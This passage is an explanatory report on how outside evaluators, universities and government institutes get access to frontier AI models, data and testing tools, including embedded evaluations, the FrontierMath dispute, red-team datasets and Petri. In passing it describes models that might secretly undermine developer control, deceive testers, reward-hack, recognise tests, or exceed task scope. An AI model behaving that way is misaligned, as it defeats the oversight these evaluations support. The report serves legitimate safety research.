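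OpenAI redacted non-public information from the investigators' report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually got, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But even without a veto, a company can influence what investigators write if they hope to be invited back. The investigators acknowledged that, when writing and redacting the report, they were influenced by the worry that developers might not invite evaluators in after the next serious incident.

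The incident led AI executives to make large promises about outside evaluation. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies and publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access". Leading AI executives then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that commits them to independent evaluation but does not explain how that evaluation should work.

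The companies were less generous in private negotiations, at least at first. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of these people said Anthropic had softened its position by October 8. The companies worried that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, and another was to bar evaluators from working at two companies at the same time.

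Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that the evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, although it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text. Reuters relied on anonymous sources for its account of the negotiations, but also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

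Clauses like that are common in the technology industry, but they cause more trouble in AI evaluation because a trade secret may also be evidence of risk. If a model learned to deceive its testers because of some detail in its training, for example, the evaluator would want to publish that detail and the company would want to keep it from competitors.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA.

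METR also wanted to run its own experiments on unreleased models. It said evaluators doing this work should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. That would include the training code and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### Anthropic's three tiers

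The day after METR's proposal, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators.

Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which had been hoping for this kind of work in 2024, is now in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

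Evaluators in the second tier get more information and the right to publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but evaluators can challenge them in public. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator in this tier so far.

Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company computers, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

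Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share details when an assessment depends on them. This means even the best-placed outsiders at Anthropic can't study its models' architecture, which an academic can do with a downloaded open-weight model. But the academic can't ask the engineers why they trained the model as they did, or read about what went wrong during training.

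Anthropic cannot veto METR's report on the company's risks, incidents or practices, but it can require METR to remove material that falls into narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks that Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing material. Readers would then know that METR objected to the redactions, but they couldn't judge who was right. METR has also said that its report will describe the scope, access and limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

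The six members of the embedded team also have to keep their work secret from their colleagues at METR, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank understands its own risks better than outsiders do. The company admits the comparison is imperfect. The comparison's biggest weakness is that a bank examiner works for a regulator, which the bank did not choose and cannot send away.

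Money could also be a problem. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. METR comes close to this standard. It takes free usage credits from the companies but no payment. METR says it relies mainly on donations and refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies.

The consultancy Accenture is a harder case because it helps businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in customers trusting the technology. Its AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic noted in September that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

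### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI offers them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each organisation's access depends on its task.

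Apollo Research is asking whether models could secretly work against their developers. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI testing four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining human control, that strong tests cannot bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. In the first stage, the team will have access to selected unreleased models, training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

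METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts many tasks and the behaviour that scores well is strengthened. METR can test versions of the model saved during the run, read records of the model's attempts, and choose its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle to a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet agreed on its scope.

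According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research lab will spend six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). A second assessment of about eight weeks may follow in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

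Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems fair. The analysis may well make the models safer, but it is a weaker check on OpenAI than a report written for the public.

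The best test of Altman's promise is what the assessors can learn from employees, since a new employee would learn a great deal by asking colleagues. Apollo can talk freely only with staff OpenAI approved in advance. If other employees approach Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

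Apollo's publication terms add another restriction. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

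These rules usefully let Apollo warn readers about gaps, but they also give OpenAI several chances to keep information out of a report. Engineers may also be reluctant to say much. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back.

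OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. METR sets its own priorities and Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, so Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, goes too far in arguing that an investigation cannot be independent if its subject has the final say over so much of it. But "employee-like" is the wrong description. None of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is one of the main reasons to embed an outside assessor.

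### The UK institute's access in 2026

Britain's government institute, like the non-profits, depends on voluntary agreements. After Anthropic declined to give it Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch on September 1, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

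Three more models came out on September 22: Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share them with the British institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The companies did not respond when ITPro asked them to confirm the report.

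A request to wait is less restrictive than a ban, and the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. But if the institute has to wait until launch day, it can no longer influence the decision to release the model. If Politico was right, the British government could not test Opus 5.5 before its release, but METR, a Californian non-profit, did, and published a summary of its evaluation the day the model came out.

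In October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so the announcement doesn't show whether the institute had received every model it missed in September. He also conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

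### What universities get

Anthropic and OpenAI have not named any university as an embedded evaluator. Most academics use the same public products as everyone else, after release, and see only what the model writes. But they can publish without asking the company if they have followed its terms of use.

Some company programmes make this research cheaper or quicker. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given safety researchers free credits for running their models through a programming interface, which allows more tests but not deeper access. In December 2024, OpenAI also invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its o3 models. This let researchers start testing sooner, but only if OpenAI selected them.

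OpenAI made its largest offer to universities in July 2026. Through ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, it plans to give free accounts to 10,000 people at first and to 100,000 by the end of 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*. Participants must belong to selected institutions. They get GPT-5.6 Sol Pro (the latest model at the time), practical help from OpenAI and the right to invite four colleagues. The programme is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research.

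The programme's free chat accounts are generous help for a chemist who works with data, but they do not let anyone inspect the model. A safety researcher with a free account gets no checkpoints, training records or monitoring logs. A chat account is probably also a poor way to run a benchmark that needs a thousand automated attempts. Counting the programme as access for AI safety research would therefore greatly overstate what universities can see.

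The table compares the main arrangements. The entries for the embedded evaluators describe the terms announced in October and November 2026.

| Group | Depth | Timing | Publication rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems and staff, but not architecture, customer data or privileged legal material | From training onwards | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can challenge publicly |
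| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | After Anthropic has written it | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Four months, covering training, testing and internal use | Two reports, with redactions whose effects Apollo can explain |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from one large training run | Covers training | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
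| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment tests and their results, selected models and researchers | Six weeks, covering released and unreleased models | Can publish, but not results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings | During training | Mostly reports to OpenAI; some public findings |
| UK AISI | Varies by agreement | Usually before release | Publishes some results |
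| Universities | Outputs of commercial models; weights of open ones | Usually after release | No company approval needed |

Researchers who are freest to publish generally have the least access to commercial models. Academics can partly get around this by studying open-weight models in depth and testing commercial ones from outside. This works well if the two kinds of model behave alike, but academics can't check whether they do.

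### Models that the public cannot use

Companies have always had a model in development that outsiders couldn't test. This matters more when the internal model is much stronger than the public one and staff already use it for real work. An academic who studies the public model may then describe risks the company dealt with months ago, while the newer risks come from a model the academic has never seen.

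Universities normally get access to a model by waiting for its release, but some models may never be released. ITPro has reported that OpenAI would not release its next Astra model because of safety worries, after an agent failed to stay within the scope of its tasks. Researchers would have good reason to study a model like that.

Embedded evaluators can fill part of the gap, but their evidence may not reach many people. Transluce can examine unreleased models at OpenAI, but it can't share its results about internal-only models with the public. Anthropic's approach is to let evaluators see material that it cannot publish and have them share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with everyone else. This works best if other people can judge the reasoning.

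In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. Auditors can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on what accounts should contain, but AI evaluators have no comparable standard. Cotra therefore wants more of the evidence made public so that other researchers can argue about it. Security limits how much can be published, since some of the same evidence would help attackers.

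*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment of at least three subjects: how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what they permit those agents to do, and whether their models are aligned. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. OpenAI's six-week and four-month assessments are much more limited.

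The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to the news outlet Transformer. These evaluators would not need an invitation from the company. The Act was still a discussion draft in the US Congress in early December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. GovAI's quarterly reports might be more useful to academics, who could read them without having anyone inside a company.

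## What data is shared, and what is kept back?

Readers of an evaluator's report usually need the underlying data to check its conclusion or investigate a different question. AI companies hold most of that data, and their best reason for withholding it depends on the type of data.

| Kind of data | Who holds it | Who else could use it | Strongest reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User conversations | Developers | Researchers studying how AI affects people | Privacy |
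| Red-team transcripts | Developers, outside evaluators, some universities | Researchers building defences | Misuse, because an attack may still work |
| Test questions and answers | Whoever wrote or paid for the test | Anyone who wants to check a score | Publication can spoil the test |
| Incident records | Developers, and sometimes the victims | Evaluators, regulators, other developers | Misuse, until someone fixes the weakness |
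| Training and evaluation logs | Developers, with some access for embedded evaluators | Researchers studying why models misbehave | Commercial value |

The commercial argument for withholding logs of a model's answers is that rivals can train their own models on them, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns that use networks of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The company estimates that new defences have cut the data these campaigns collect by 90 to 99%. A public archive of millions of transcripts would give rivals similar material for free.

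This argument is much weaker for incident records, since a few dozen case files would hardly help anyone train a model. The risk of misuse is a better reason to withhold them, but that risk falls once the company has fixed the weakness. Developers publish some cases of misuse, as Anthropic did in September 2026. Outsiders can learn from these that a kind of misuse has happened, but not how often.

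### Who can study users' conversations?

Academics who want to know how people use chatbots can read the companies' own analyses or study public collections of conversations. One widely used collection is WildChat, whose creators offered free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations recorded. But people who accept such an offer may not be typical users.

The companies' analyses cover far more people but are hard to compare. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each analysed about a million conversations and Microsoft about 200,000. All three had an AI model match conversations to a US government list of work tasks, but Anthropic used narrower tasks than the others. Any apparent difference between the work of Claude's users and Copilot's may therefore come partly from the categories. The companies also choose what to leave out. OpenAI's figures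 for September 2026 exclude business accounts and its coding tool, Codex, so they probably understate professional use, as the company acknowledges.

Outsiders can't check any of these figures against the conversations. As Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, researchers from Stanford, MIT and elsewhere built the AI Observatory to provide an independent source. It combines seven existing datasets that people had agreed to share, with 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. That averages fewer than 500 conversations per model, which is not much for studying anything rare.

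### The Anthropic Insights pilot

In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers write questions about its usage data and ran the analysis itself. Anthropic (2026) believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. It chose Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR as partners. Two of the three are university groups, so academics gained an opportunity that the embedded evaluations did not give them.

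Each partner wrote questions, such as what task the user was working on or whether the assistant pushed back. Claude then read every conversation in a sample and answered each question. The software, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), counted the answers to multiple-choice questions. It grouped similar open-ended answers, and Claude wrote a description of each group. The software dropped any group with too few conversations or accounts. Partners received only the descriptions and the counts.

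The partners first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. They revised the questions, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed them. Anthropic then ran the questions, at its own expense, on conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford each got results from about 250,000 conversations with the Claude.ai chatbot, and METR got results from about 250,000 with Claude Code, a programming tool.

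Before handing over the results, Anthropic staff read every group description. In each study they altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups, which covered 3.0% to 4.3% of the conversations, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). Where users had broken the company's rules, staff generally left in what the users had attempted and removed details of how they had got around the safeguards. Staff told the partners about every change and briefly explained why. The percentages don't count one Oxford question, which Anthropic dropped because it suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

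The partners then had about 60 days to analyse the results and write a first draft. Under the contracts, Anthropic could review drafts only for users' privacy, information that would help people misuse Claude, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the partners could publish what they liked, including findings inconvenient for the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how partners had described its method.

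Anthropic also wanted to know whether the results could expose its users, because even a table of counts can reveal details about a single conversation. If a group contains 100 conversations and the table lists 70 with low frustration and 29 with medium, a reader can work out that the remaining one was high, even though the software suppressed that figure. Anthropic gave the results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording.

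In future studies, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group. This will protect people better but hide rarer uses of Claude, which researchers who study harm may most want to see.

### What the partners found

The Stanford group has published a full paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It reports that people directed the work and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations. About half the conversations involved some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, and in 79% of those the user tried to fix the problem.

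Claude rated 56% of the tasks as consequential or high-stakes, meaning roughly that they affected other people or would be hard to undo. Anthropic's summary overstates this by saying that over half of Claude conversations involved such tasks. Because 34% of conversations contained no task to rate, the share of all conversations is about 37%.

The Oxford and METR results were still preliminary when Anthropic described them in August. The Oxford group found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. METR compared Claude's guesses of how long tasks would have taken without AI to the time they took. Newer models seemed to save more time.

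### How reliable are the labels?

All these findings depend on Claude having labelled the conversations correctly, and the partners couldn't read the conversations to check. Claude will also answer a question about a conversation that contains no relevant evidence. Anthropic gives the made-up example of a study that asks about each user's attitude to running. Claude might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, because people usually read sitting down.

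Anthropic's own researchers catch such mistakes by rewording a question many times over several weeks. The partners couldn't do this, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Testing questions on WildChat was meant to make up for this, but WildChat's users do more casual and creative things than Claude's users, and some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the Claude data.

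The Stanford group's checks were also quite weak. For each question, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with a small Claude model's, which matched only 56% of the time. They then reworded the instructions until the model got every label right, but they tested the new wording on the same ten conversations they had used to improve it. Even with ten new conversations, a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy of only about 70%.

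Their next check used 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers were spread. For a question with *K* possible answers, let *p*ᵢ be the share of conversations that received answer *i*. The measure is

*H* / log *K*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

The score is 0 if every conversation gets the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common. It was 0.75 for the question about how consequential a task was, so the answers varied between conversations. They may not have been correct, since a model that picked its answers at random would score almost 1.

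A larger sample wouldn't help much, because with 250,000 conversations the sampling margin of error is already only about 0.2 percentage points for a figure near 50%. Mislabelling could easily cause a much larger error. In an earlier in-house study of 4.5 million conversations, Anthropic accepted its labels once Claude and human readers agreed more than 80% of the time, which still leaves room for many mistakes.

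The Oxford study is more exposed to this problem because Claude judged both its own behaviour and the user's mood. Anthropic warns that its published accuracy figures cover only conversation topics, not judgements like these. If Claude tends to assume that a friendly exchange was pleasant for both sides, the link between its warmth and users' good mood could come partly from the labelling.

For the Stanford paper, Anthropic included only conversations from people on its Free, Pro and Max plans and left out business customers and software that connects directly to its models. The paper discusses professional work, but its data contain little information about companies that have built Claude into their operations.

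Anthropic also chose the research groups. It already knew them, they had expertise it lacked, and it trusted them to cope with the problems of a first attempt. This was sensible for a pilot, but a company that selects its partners can avoid its harshest critics without interfering in a study. None of the findings so far is very embarrassing for Anthropic, so the promise that partners could publish bad news has not been seriously tested. Other researchers can now register their interest in taking part.

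The pilot still gave two university groups far better data than they could have collected themselves. Anthropic has published the same aggregated results that the partners received, so anyone can redo the analysis, though not the labelling. The most useful improvement would be to ask some Claude users for permission to show researchers their conversations, and to test the questions on those conversations instead of on WildChat.

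### Why test questions leak

The main reason to keep test questions back is to stop models from learning them, rather than to protect privacy. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web. If that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, which researchers call contamination, a model may learn them and give correct answers that it could not have worked out. This often happens by accident, because people copy test questions into papers, forums and code, and the developer may not notice them in the training data.

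Developers can also spoil a test without training on it. If they run the test on many experimental versions of a model and keep changing whatever lowers the score, the score will gradually improve more than the ability the test was supposed to measure.

A private test set prevents most of this. It isn't perfectly secure, because testing a commercial model normally means sending the questions to the developer's computers. Outsiders also can't check whether the questions are clear and the answers correct, so they have to trust whoever runs the test.

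### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has had trouble with both leaks and errors in FrontierMath, its benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped to create it, and none of the six leading models tested could solve more than 2% of the problems. To prevent leaks, contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email.

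On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a FrontierMath score of about 25%. Epoch did not publicly acknowledge OpenAI's support for the benchmark until then. In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the problem writers had not known about the funding, in a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the FrontierMath benchmark and owned them all, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch would hold back. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, according to a reply to critics by Epoch's associate director,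 Tamay Besiroglu, quoted in Fortune (2025).

Besiroglu apologised. The contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. Epoch later confirmed that it could still have told all the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it had told only some of them. This was the worst part of the affair, because people who might have refused to help a company improve its models were not given the choice.

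It is less clear whether the arrangement made o3's score misleading. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was genuine but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. Several critics wanted OpenAI to put in writing its promise not to train on the problems. One contributor replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it. Others worried that OpenAI could use the benchmark to guide its research even if it never trained on the problems.

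Withholding the 50 solutions was supposed to settle such doubts. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still own and see the questions. His objection is fair, because a rich company could pay mathematicians to solve 50 problems. But the company would have to cheat deliberately, and withholding the solutions at least protects against answers getting into the training data by accident.

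Epoch has since been able to check for signs of an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, in the three easier tiers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions it lacked. In the hardest tier, where Epoch keeps 20 of the 48 problems private, the model solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had never seen and 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the easier tiers had only 53 held-out problems, so even a ten-point gap could be chance.

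Secrecy did not protect every problem. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved one of the hardest by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The mathematician who wrote the problem hadn't known the preprint existed.

### The cost of private answers

The benchmark also contained far more errors than Epoch AI had estimated. By the time Epoch AI launched it, a second review of a sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI later knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

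In the end, Epoch corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's 350 problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The ranking of the models stayed much the same, but their scores all rose, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). So for a year and a half, the benchmark had understated the models' mathematical ability.

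Outsiders had little chance of finding these errors. Epoch has made only 12 problems public, and it shows full records of models' attempts only for those, since a record would reveal the problem. If all the problems had been public, mathematicians would probably have spotted many of the mistakes much sooner, but the scores would soon have become hard to trust because models could have been trained on the problems.

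After the dispute, Epoch AI promised that contributors would learn about funding and data access before they started work. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the original FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch later produced another set of problems, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, with funding from Schmidt Sciences. It charges for access to the programs that check solutions to these problems, and promises to grant that access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity".

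The newer benchmark also avoids much of the conflict between secrecy and checking, because it uses problems that nobody had solved. Epoch AI can publish the questions without leaking answers, and a program can check any solution a model produces. Epoch has done the same with 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

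Once somebody solves a problem, the answer can enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI (2026) therefore gives the date of each solution to the Erdős problems. By late October 2026 there were 17 solutions, all more recent than the training data of any model Epoch had tested. This works well in mathematics but would be hard to copy in most safety testing, because no program can check whether a model's advice would help someone make a poison, and nobody would want to publish the correct answer.

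### What happens to red-team transcripts?

Despite the risk of misuse, researchers have released a good deal of red-team data. Anthropic published a large set of attacks on its own models with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) because few such collections were available. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) counts 38,961 attacks in the set, mostly conversations of one to four turns. Each attack is listed with the type of model and the attacker's rating of its success, from 0 to 4. Human reviewers labeled the kind of attack for only 742 of them, about 2%.

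Anthropic's dataset is more useful than a list of successful attacks because it also includes failed ones. Researchers can, for example, compare how often attacks worked on different types of model. The dataset's main weakness now is that the models it covers predate ChatGPT.

Later collections cover other kinds of attack. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) lists several, including one of jailbreaks that researchers gathered from public forums. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) presents a public dataset of successful attacks that people carried out over several messages. On legal advice, the research team removed the models' replies and many of the requests about biological, chemical and computer security, but kept the attackers' messages, their tactics and some of the settings.

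This is a reasonable compromise, but readers can't see what the models said. They have to accept the team's judgement that an attack succeeded, and they can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

The settings matter because they can change how a model replies to the same words. One setting is the system message, the instructions that a company building a product gives the model before the user types anything. A model may answer a question about breaking into a network if the company has told it that it is helping a security team, and refuse otherwise. Someone who saw only the question and the answer might conclude that the model's safeguards had failed.

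Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. At a temperature of 0, the model almost always picks the most likely next word, so an attack that works once will probably work again. At a temperature of 1, a different attack might work once in 50 attempts. Both would look the same in a dataset of successful attacks, although a company would want to fix the first more urgently. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know the temperature and how many attempts failed.

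A full record would also give the exact version of the model, the tools it could use, any filters on its inputs and outputs, and the limits on its time and length. Epoch publishes most of this for FrontierMath, including the 30-second limit on running a model's code. Red teams could often do the same. A company may want to keep its filters secret, but an attacker who already has the prompt would gain little from knowing the temperature or the number of failed attempts.

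## How are testing methods shared, and who decides what counts as a good test?

Evaluators share their methods more freely than their data. A program for running tests usually contains no private conversations or working attacks, and sharing it saves other organisations from writing much the same program. AISI and Anthropic each built a tool that soon became widely used among other evaluators. The field has been slower to agree on what makes a test good.

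### Inspect

To find out whether a model can break into a practice computer network, a tester needs software that gives the model instructions, lets it run commands on an isolated machine, records what it does and scores the result. UK AISI released Inspect, a free toolkit for this, in May 2024. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research switched from its own software to Inspect after a three-month trial, METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and other government bodies adopted it. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect.

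Apollo said that some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. It also liked the support, writing in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that AISI's developers often answered complex questions within minutes or hours. A university group with few programmers would presumably save even more time, though AISI names no university among the toolkit's users.

Universities supply some of the tests. Inspect Evals, a companion collection, has more than 200 ready-made tests, including SWE-bench, a set of programming problems that began at Princeton and the University of Chicago. AISI built the collection with Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Toronto research institute (Allaire, *Announcing Inspect Evals*). Many of Vector's researchers also hold university posts. Vector has also written an add-on, listed in UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions*, that gives Inspect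 another way to isolate a model's commands.

Under UK AISI's *Technical Contribution Guide*, a test submitted to the collection should have a clear scoring method and existing results for at least one frontier model, so that the maintainers can check that their version gives similar scores. Tests from major AI companies, credible academic groups and well-known evaluators take priority over those from less prominent sources. Generality Labs, the London non-profit that now maintains the collection, accepts code only from people it has approved in advance, according to its page for *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. Anyone else can report a mistake or list a test they host themselves.

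These rules should keep out broken code, but they don't establish whether a test measures what its name suggests. A faithful copy of a poor benchmark would meet them.

### Petri

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for automating some of a human red-teamer's work. A researcher writes a short scenario, such as one where a model could hide an accounting error from its employer. An AI model called the auditor then acts out the scenario with the target model over several turns. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for deception, sycophancy and other behaviour. For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models.

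Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic handed the tool's development to a non-profit, Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic hoped that people at other companies would then accept the results as neutral. Meridian's founder, JJ Allaire, also created Inspect. Both tools are now independent of any AI developer, but many organisations rely on the same few people to maintain them, and a mistake in either tool could affect all their results.

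Researchers can also adapt Petri, so two papers that report Petri results may have used different tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of models that had learned to cheat during training, kept 101 of the tool's 173 scenarios and eight of its 38 scoring categories. Some of the omitted categories had nothing to do with safety, such as how funny the model was. But the team also dropped categories that didn't show differences between models, which another team might have kept.

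Another weakness of Petri is that models often realize they are being tested. Anthropic's newest version has an add-on called Dish that copies the instructions and software a model would have in real use. This should make the tests harder to recognize, but it helps only testers who know what those instructions and software are. Academics may have to guess at details that the developer already has.

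The judge can also make mistakes, and many tools besides Petri have one. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming tools, 18 of which could run tests directly. More than half of those 18 used AI to score the answers. CSET found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable the scores were, and found no tool with a built-in way for people to do the scoring.

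### METR's time horizons

METR's original study found that the 50% time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to a review on emptysqua.re, a programmer's blog.

The measurement depends on the people who do the tasks as well as on the models. Suppose four people attempt a task. Three finish it, in one, two and four hours, and the fourth gives up. METR ignores the failure and takes the geometric mean of the other three times:

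(1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2 hours

If the fourth person had kept going and finished in 16 hours, the result would have been

(1 × 2 × 4 × 16)^(1/4) ≈ 3.4 hours

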